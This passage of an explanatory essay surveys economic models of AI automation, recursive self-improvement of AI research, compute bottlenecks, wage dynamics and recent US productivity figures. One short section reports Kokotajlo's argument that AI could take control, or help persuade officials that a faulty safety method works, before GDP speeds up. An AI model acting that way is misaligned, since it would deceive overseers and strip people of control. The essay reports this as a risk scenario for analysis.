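A later estimate falls between the two. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts that AI will raise TFP and output by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. In this projection, growth returns almost to its old trend once adoption is complete.

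Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put these estimates on a common scale in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute published in September. Their task model runs to 2030 with σ set at 0.5. It covers only cognitive work and does not assign probabilities to its scenarios.

| Scenario | Human tasks done with AI in 2030, by 2024 pay | Output above the path without AI | Growth in 2030 | Closest earlier work |
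|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4 percent | 1.6 percent | 2.4 percent | Acemoglu |
| Substantial | 12 percent | 8.3 percent | 5.4 percent | Aghion and Bunel |
| Extreme | 30 percent | 32 percent | 15.4 percent | Davidson, GATE |

Output rises by more than TFP in every scenario because firms also add capital. In the modest scenario, TFP is 0.7 percent higher by 2030, so the economy reaches the TFP gain that Acemoglu projects over ten years several years early.

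The researchers' estimates for mid-2026 allow a similar check. AI affected an estimated 14 percent of tasks, people used it for those tasks about 10 percent of the time, and using it cut costs by around 30 percent. With labour earning 60 percent of income, Acemoglu's method gives a productivity gain of about 0.3 percent already, almost half of what he expected by 2034. This gain is calculated from rates of use and has not been measured directly.

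Measured productivity may also be starting to rise. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains found in individual studies were not yet visible in national statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. An effect as small as the one Acemoglu predicts would not be visible in one year's figures, so if AI explains the revision, Acemoglu's estimate was too low.

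### Why compute-based projections are so much faster

Davidson's median simulation takes three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. If half of the 19 percent of tasks that people still do are cognitive, the share of tasks done by people would fall from about 17 to 9.5 percent over those three years, an automation rate of roughly 20 percent a year. The conversion is crude, since Davidson weights tasks by pay and Jones and Tonetti count them equally, but the result is more than ten times the rate since 1950.

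The models also use different values of σ, which is 0.3 in the March version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, about 0.6 in *GATE* and two thirds in Davidson's model. The table shows how much growth comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks, if investment supplies enough machines.

| Automation rate | σ = 0.3 | σ = two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 percent a year | 2.4 percent | 5.1 percent |
| 20 percent a year | 29 percent | 60 percent |

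Bayesian Investor attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, but in this comparison σ accounts for a factor of about two and the automation rate for a factor of twelve. Jones's own work also supports a larger role for the automation rate. The extreme scenario he helped write has 15 percent growth in 2030, even though tasks are still complements, because it assumes that AI spreads quickly.

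The automation rates differ because different things drive them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI can speed up research only by making the whole economy richer. If AI raises output by 10 percent, research spending also rises by 10 percent, and ideas grow by 1.1 percent a year instead of 1.0. Korinek and colleagues use a similar rule, and even in their extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. They say this is probably a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Coey objects that a single stock of ideas cannot represent AI that improves AI. In Davidson's model, AI improves AI directly, and companies can also increase spending on training much faster than the economy grows.

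Machines begin with 81 percent of tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model and 10 percent in GATE, but the gap is smaller than it looks because GATE counts only work that people do now. The projections depend more on how hard the remaining tasks are. Jones and Tonetti fit a curve to the order in which machines took over tasks between 1950 and 2023 and extend it to the rest, while Davidson and the GATE team guess how much computing the rest will take. The historical curve is at least based on observations, but it will be a poor guide if general-purpose AI learns many of the remaining tasks at once, as Bayesian Investor expects.

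Some of the disagreement comes from forecasting different things. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) allows no substitution between research tasks, which is stricter than anything Jones and Tonetti assume. It still reaches 99 percent automation of AI research within about six years, because the share of tasks AI can do depends on how efficient its software is, and bottlenecks only limit how much the research speeds up. All American research and development is about 3.5 percent of output, and AI research is only part of that. METR's forecast could therefore come true while national growth stayed near 2 percent, until the resulting systems began to take over other work.

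## Automating research and the strength of its bottlenecks

Automating research can speed up the rest of automation, because research produces the machines and software that automate more tasks. This feedback is weak in Jones and Tonetti's projections, where AI adds to research only by making the whole economy richer. It is much stronger if AI does the research itself, as in the Full Takeoff Model.

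AI research may be one of the first fields where this happens. Much of the work is programming and mathematics, at which AI has improved quickly. A computer can check many of the results, for example by measuring how much computing a new training method saves. The work also needs no robots. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research while the rest of the economy has changed little.

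### When AI progress sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips. Automating all research is not enough to produce this acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new improvements may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

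Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed number of chips. Once the algorithms are twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, they finish it in three quarters of the time the last one took. If it takes three times as much research, they need 1.5 times as long.

| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers, relative to the start | Months, if each doubling takes 1.5 times the research of the last | Months, if it takes 3 times |
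|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Fourth | 8 | 5 | 41 |
| Fifth | 16 | 4 | 61 |

Davidson puts the condition as a question. When the total research done so far doubles, how many times does the efficiency of the software double? If each doubling of efficiency takes q times as much research as the one before, the answer is

$$r = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln q}$$

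Progress accelerates if r is above one. In the table, r is about 1.7 in the faster case and 0.6 in the slower one. For AI software, r plays much the same role as Φ does for the whole economy in Jones and Tonetti's model.

The table assumes that people do none of the research. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy considers a case where they still do some. Each technological advance takes twice as much work as the last, and every research task is essential. Machines take over 2.3 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and the number of human researchers grows by 0.7 percent. The number of people on each remaining task therefore grows by 3 percent a year and doubles in about 23 years, so each advance takes about 23 years whether machines do 1 percent of the tasks or 99 percent.

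Progress is steady in this case because the automation rate is constant, but automation may speed up as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI: the same chips do more research, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. If people are the bottleneck, only the second effect helps much, because it lets them concentrate on fewer tasks.

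### Software, chips and money

AI progress also depends on better chips and on money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

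Two fields can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose that 1 percent better software raises the yearly improvement in software by 0.8 percent and the yearly improvement in chips by 0.3 percent, and that the same holds with chips and software swapped. If only software improves, its growth rate falls, because the yearly improvement rises by a smaller percentage than the software itself. If both get 1 percent better, the yearly improvement in each rises by 1.1 percent, and both growth rates rise. If better chips helped software but better software did not help chips, growth in both fields would eventually slow.

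In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5 percent of other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), and this result suggests that an explosion would need very little automation outside software research. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

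Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, roughly estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops would sustain acceleration by itself in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It gives better software about 50 percent, better chip technology 65 percent, and the production of more chips 80 percent. Chip production, the most likely of the three, is probably also the slowest, because a chip factory takes years to build.

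These predictions are far outside the range in which economists have tested such models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that the tests used growth rates of a few percent a year.

### Weak links among research tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, is more cautious. He treats research as a list of essential tasks and asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget could make progress if AI improved. The limit, when machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they do, is

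$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \left(\frac{1}{h\,(1-s)}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

where h is the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do, and s is the share of research spending that now goes to machines and other non-labour inputs. He sets s at one third and σ at 0.5 in his main examples. The table adds a column for the lower σ that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

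| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times | 4.8 times |
| 75 percent | 36 times | 13 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times | 48 times |

Even the first row is a high estimate, because it assumes that every research machine, including microscopes and particle accelerators, becomes infinitely productive. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, the maximum falls from 2.25 times to 1.44 times.

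In this model, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however intelligent it is. If AI does 80 percent of them, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that speed-up. The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does them. Slow fields would also hold back the wider economy, since faster progress in software does little to make up for slow progress in developing new drugs.

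Benjamin Jones takes his σ from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated, in hundreds of fields, how a research team's output depends on its members. The median σ was about 0.5. This estimate is evidence about how well researchers make up for one another, and it may not apply to AI and laboratory equipment.

His limits are compatible with the explosion that Davidson and colleagues simulate. The limits apply to the immediate effect of one improvement in AI, while in the simulation faster research produces better AI, which automates more tasks. Benjamin Jones also expects enormous speed-ups where nearly all the work is thinking, as in pure mathematics or software design. AI research would be in that group if it did not need so many experiments.

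### Can more researchers replace experiments?

To test a new training method, researchers usually have to train a model with it. If computing power for these experiments is scarce, extra AI researchers may have little to do. How much they could add depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates how much faster software could improve if the number of researchers became unlimited while the chips stayed the same. He assumes that labour and computing start with equal weight.

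| σ between research labour and computing | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Epoch AI argued for a σ of about 0.7, based on a study of American manufacturing. Davidson replies that such studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, while automated research could multiply labour many thousands of times. Automated researchers would also become smarter, and better researchers could run smaller experiments and stop failing ones early. In a survey, eight human AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

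Davidson also points out that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

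This reply is weaker than it sounds, because laboratories were hiring quickly over the same period and some of the improvements work well only in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that estimates of the return to research may credit software with gains that growing computing power made possible. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms would eventually stop helping if training runs stopped growing.

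The maximum speed-up also depends on the starting balance between labour and computing. In a comment on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a reader imagined a world with today's chips and one slow researcher, Bob. Applied to that world in the same way, the formula would imply that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed up Bob's work only modestly, which is absurd. The maximum would be higher than in the table if laboratories are short of researchers today, but it could also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight is a third instead of a half, the maximum at a σ of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8, which is in the range Davidson finds implausible.

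In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the laboratories' use of computing per employee rose more than proportionally. This gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers could easily replace computing power.

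Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew so fast. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all. With σ below one, software can sustain an explosion on fixed chips only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

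The data cannot show which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time and assumed it was always a third of training computing. That implies the number of large experiments never changed, which is one of the things they needed to measure.

When σ is one, between their two results, scarce computing power sets no upper limit on research but still lowers its return. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give computing two thirds of the weight in research, so doubling the number of researchers raises research input by only 26 percent. The effective return falls to about a third of what it would otherwise be, which puts it below one. They suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams to see how much the budgets affect progress.

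Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software will raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year without new chips. That probability is high for such an extreme outcome, though he does not consider it the most likely one.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues ask how much each gain in AI ability has raised research productivity, an approach that doesn't require a value for σ. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their calibration, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of research input has produced about one doubling of efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, 4.5 extra points must therefore double research productivity, or raise it by about 15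 percent per point.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. In February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's models then improved by 16 points, and its staff later reported being four times as productive with AI, which implies a gain of about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research productivity by 48 percent, but the next doubling would still take about a third longer if the number of people and chips stayed the same.

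The 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only part of research. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises research input by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point. But the 15 percent threshold may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the same growth in research input, the threshold would be about 7 percent. The gain per point in AI research could therefore be above or below the threshold, though below seems more likely. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising.

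Most other figures from laboratories describe how much work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

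Such figures can rise much faster than research does. If coding takes a quarter of researchers' time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast. Other sciences may have a similar gap. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study in which natural scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by about 5 percent.

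AI may be getting better at choosing the next step in research, which is harder to automate than coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But recent models still often fail at complex debugging.

Higher research productivity does not always speed up progress, because improvements may also be getting harder to find. In that case, AI could be a large part of what keeps progress at its old pace, just as electricity and semiconductors may have kept American growth from slowing. To help determine whether progress is accelerating, Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances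 comes from AI. They found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running AI for research.

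## When gradual automation can still produce sudden change

Task-based models usually produce smooth change because their tasks differ widely in difficulty. As AI steadily improves, it takes over a few tasks at a time, and people move to the others. If most of the remaining tasks were about equally difficult, the same steady progress could automate nearly all of them within a few years.

Suppose a task's difficulty is the effective compute AI needs to do it, and effective compute grows tenfold every year. Difficulties follow a bell curve, and AI reaches the middle of the curve in year 10. The table compares a wide curve, where the middle two thirds of tasks take eight years to automate, with a narrow one, where they take two years.

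| Year | Tasks AI can do, wide spread | Tasks AI can do, narrow spread |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 percent | 0 percent |
| 8 | 31 percent | 2 percent |
| 10 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 11 | 60 percent | 84 percent |
| 12 | 69 percent | 98 percent |
| 16 | 93 percent | 100 percent |

AI improves at the same speed in both columns. But between years 10 and 11, it automates more than a fifth of the remaining human tasks if task difficulties are spread out, and more than two thirds if they cluster. In the clustered case, someone who saw AI doing 2 percent of tasks in year 8 would have little reason to expect it to do 98 percent four years later.

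### Do difficulties cluster?

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for such jumps in AI's performance on office work. They gave 41 language models realistic examples of more than 6,000 job tasks that involve text, and asked people with experience of each job whether a manager would accept the result without edits. The best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025.

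AI's success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long, whereas METR's earlier tests, mostly on software, had found a steep drop. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI improves like a rising tide, so workers are unlikely to see it go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding.

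This is good evidence against sudden jumps in ability, at least for text, but weaker evidence against sudden adoption. Average success ranged only from 50 percent in legal work to 69 percent in installation and repair (text-based parts only), and rates rose by 8 to 10 points a year. The hardest kind of work was therefore only about two years behind the easiest. If most employers want, say, 95 percent reliability before they stop checking the output, many kinds of work could reach that level at nearly the same time.

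### How wages can rise for decades and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study how the spread of task difficulty affects wages. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and measure each task's complexity by how much computing a machine needs to do it. In their model, the maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially.

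If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines can take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year and never finish, but with a limit, automation ends on a definite date. Korinek and Suh consider a limit plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite, though a society might still reserve some tasks, such as those of judges and priests, for people.

If the number of tasks is finite, automation can finish suddenly even when the tasks are evenly spread in difficulty. Suppose people still do 40 percent of all tasks and machines take over two percentage points every year. Machines then take over 5 percent of the remaining human tasks in the first year, 20 percent when people do only 10 percent of all tasks, and half when people do only 4 percent.

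In the model, people and machines are equally good at any task both can do. While labour is scarce, and with general technology fixed at one, the wage is

$$w = \left((1-\beta)\,\frac{Y}{L}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}$$

Automation raises the wage by increasing output per worker, Y/L, but lowers it by shrinking the human share of tasks, 1 − β, which crowds workers into fewer tasks. The table applies the formula to one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and σ = 0.2. Output and wages both start at one.

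| Automated share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 percent | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80 percent | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 82 percent | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 85 percent | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 88 percent | 10.7 | 3.4 |
| 91 percent | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold and then fall by 85 percent while machines take over another 9 percent of tasks. Output keeps rising. Once 91 percent of tasks are automated, each automated task has as many machines as each human task has workers, so labour is no longer scarcer than capital and a worker earns only what a machine earns.

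The example keeps the number of machines fixed. If the economy builds more of them, labour stays scarce for longer, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. With the parameters in Korinek and Suh's simulations (including a σ of 0.5), wages grow faster as the automation rate rises to 9 percent a year, and more slowly beyond that. If the rate stays above 18 percent, wages eventually fall to the return on a machine, even though some tasks always remain for people.

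Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 1.7 percent a year is far below both thresholds. The roughly 20 percent implied by Davidson's median takeoff is just above the higher one, but that takeoff lasts only three years, and the thresholds describe the long run. The thresholds also depend on how much machines produce and how much people save.

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases, all starting with machines doing 61 percent of tasks.

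| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of remaining tasks a year, without end | rise with output, about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | complete in 20 years | rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | complete in 5 years | collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | fast at first, then a long tail of hard tasks | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

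After the collapse in the baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18 percent a year, but wages stay flat because the simulations hold general technology constant. In an extension where automation also speeds up research, workers and owners of machines can both earn more. In another extension, where minerals or other resources in fixed supply earn 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

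### Jobs that switch all at once

The switching condition compares people and machines one task at a time. But handing over a single step of a job can take more work than it saves, because someone has to explain the step to the AI and check the result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can have AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have a person check only the last one.

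Suppose a report takes five steps of 30 minutes each, and checking AI's work takes 20 minutes whether it did one step or five. If the result is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain and the person checks again. When AI succeeds at each step with probability q, a chain of n steps takes on average

$$\frac{20}{q^n}\ \text{minutes of human time}$$

At a success rate of 57 percent, no chain saves time, so a person does all five steps in 150 minutes. At 58 percent, a chain of two steps takes slightly less than the 60 minutes a person would need. The fastest arrangement is now two such chains and one step done by a person. AI's share of the steps jumps from zero to four fifths, while the total time falls by only about a minute. At 80 percent, one chain covers the whole job and takes 61 minutes.

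A small improvement in AI can shift almost all of the work from people to machines while barely changing output at first. Individual farms gave up their horses in a similar way.

Demirer and colleagues find signs of chaining in records of how people use Claude. AI does neighbouring steps together more often than would happen by chance, and it is more likely to do a given step when it also does the steps around it. Among jobs with the same share of steps suited to AI, those where these steps are scattered use less AI than those where they are grouped together.

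*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that firms would settle on partial automation for most tasks. Making AI more accurate gets steadily more expensive, so the last step to full automation often costs more than the remaining labour is worth. Both arguments can be right, because a firm might automate a long chain of tasks at once and still keep a person to check it for years.

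Sudden switches in different firms should partly average out in national figures, as they did for tractors. They may average out less for AI, because many firms use the same few models and can all get a better one on the same day.

### Electric motors in old factories

The need to reorganize work usually delays a technology's effects. In 1990, Paul David, the economic historian who studied the reaper, compared computers with electric power. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts his finding that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories around 1900, about 20 years after the light bulb.

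A factory built for steam had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts, which hardly raised productivity. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, the large gains came when engineers put a small motor on every machine. Without shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines placed in the order the materials moved.

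David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to factories of this kind. The need to reorganize had delayed the gains for decades, and they then arrived over a shorter period. Firms that redesign their work around AI could produce a similar surge, even if AI itself improves gradually.

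Such surges have been modest in the past. Syverson wrote for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026 that earlier general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. People had to plan and carry out the reorganization around those technologies, but AI might do part of that work.

### When GDP is a late warning

AI can also have major effects before it changes economic output. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought that point could easily come years before gross domestic product (GDP) accelerates.

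One reason is cost, since an AI system that costs a million dollars a day is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay that much for its advice. Another is time, since speeding up the world economy requires developing new products and building robots and factories, while winning a political struggle, or persuading officials that a faulty safety method works, may be much faster.

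Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not clearly pick up until around 1850. In one of his scenarios for AI, inventions pile up during years of slow adoption, and growth then rises from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without an intermediate period at 30 percent. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI had improved visibly and gradually beforehand.

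He also describes the reverse case, in which an AI system that costs 10,000 dollars per hour of thought might take control early but be so expensive that the economy accelerates slowly enough to pass the same test.

Kokotajlo says these arguments are not conclusive and that conquest is an imperfect analogy. The arguments give a good reason not to treat ordinary growth figures as a sign that AI is still harmless, even though they do not establish that a disaster would come before faster growth.

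### American growth in 2025 and 2026

Recent American productivity growth is strong but not unusual by historical standards. Output per hour outside farming rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since late 2019, it has grown an average of 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947.

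Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The estimate of annualized productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 was first 3.6 percent, then 4.9 percent a month later. GDP grew at a rate of 4.3 percent that quarter and 2.2 percent in the one before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*. In 2025, the quarterly rate ranged from 0.1 percent to at least 4 percent, according to figures in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

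Some of this growth comes from building data centres, which is little evidence of whether AI makes anyone more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 840 billion dollars a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. By late 2026, this spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. But about three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which statisticians subtract when they calculate GDP.

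Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that the construction boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total since mid-2024, or 0.6 percent including the effects of higher share prices. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) also finds that the contributions of AI-related investment and imports were about equal in size in the third quarter. The economist Torsten Slok estimates that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Estimates that leave out imports will be far higher than Furman's, which may explain part of the difference.

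It is harder to tell how much comes from using AI. Syverson dates the rise in productivity growth, from 1.5 to about 2.2 percent a year, to mid-2022, before most firms had AI tools. New businesses and job changes had also increased during the pandemic, which could explain the timing. Across industries, he found that productivity growth rose more in those using more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The relationship is much stronger without retail, where growth rose despite little use of AI, but he warns against excluding an industry because it doesn't fit.

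Syverson concludes that nobody can yet say how much AI has contributed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge the effect small so far and attribute the recent pickup mostly to earlier causes. Furman thinks a small gain from AI is beginning to show, but calls the signs debatable.

The figures may also understate AI's effect. If 5 of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI, the accounts include their hours but not the value of what they build, so the firm looks about 5 percent less productive than it is. Later, when the new methods raise output, the firm looks more productive than it is. Syverson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve, and his earlier work with colleagues found that the understatement can last more than a decade.

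### What each account would have predicted

If AI's effects arrive smoothly, productivity growth should rise while AI still does a minority of tasks. If they arrive abruptly, growth should stay near normal until AI can do nearly all of a job or firms have reorganized, and then jump. Growth of a little over 2 percent is equally consistent with an abrupt arrival and a smooth one with small early effects. It is mainly evidence against models in which large effects should already have appeared, such as *GATE*'s default run.

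The accounts would be easier to tell apart if AI became able to do most computer-based work. Under a smooth account with weak bottlenecks, GDP growth would pass through 4, 6 and 10 percent as AI approached that point. If growth stayed near 2 percent instead, either the remaining human tasks would be limiting output or unused AI abilities would be accumulating. GDP data could not distinguish these two explanations, but the performance of new firms designed around AI might. If these firms far outperformed established ones, as factories with a motor on every machine did, growth would probably surge once others copied them. If they did little better, the remaining human tasks would be the more likely obstacle.
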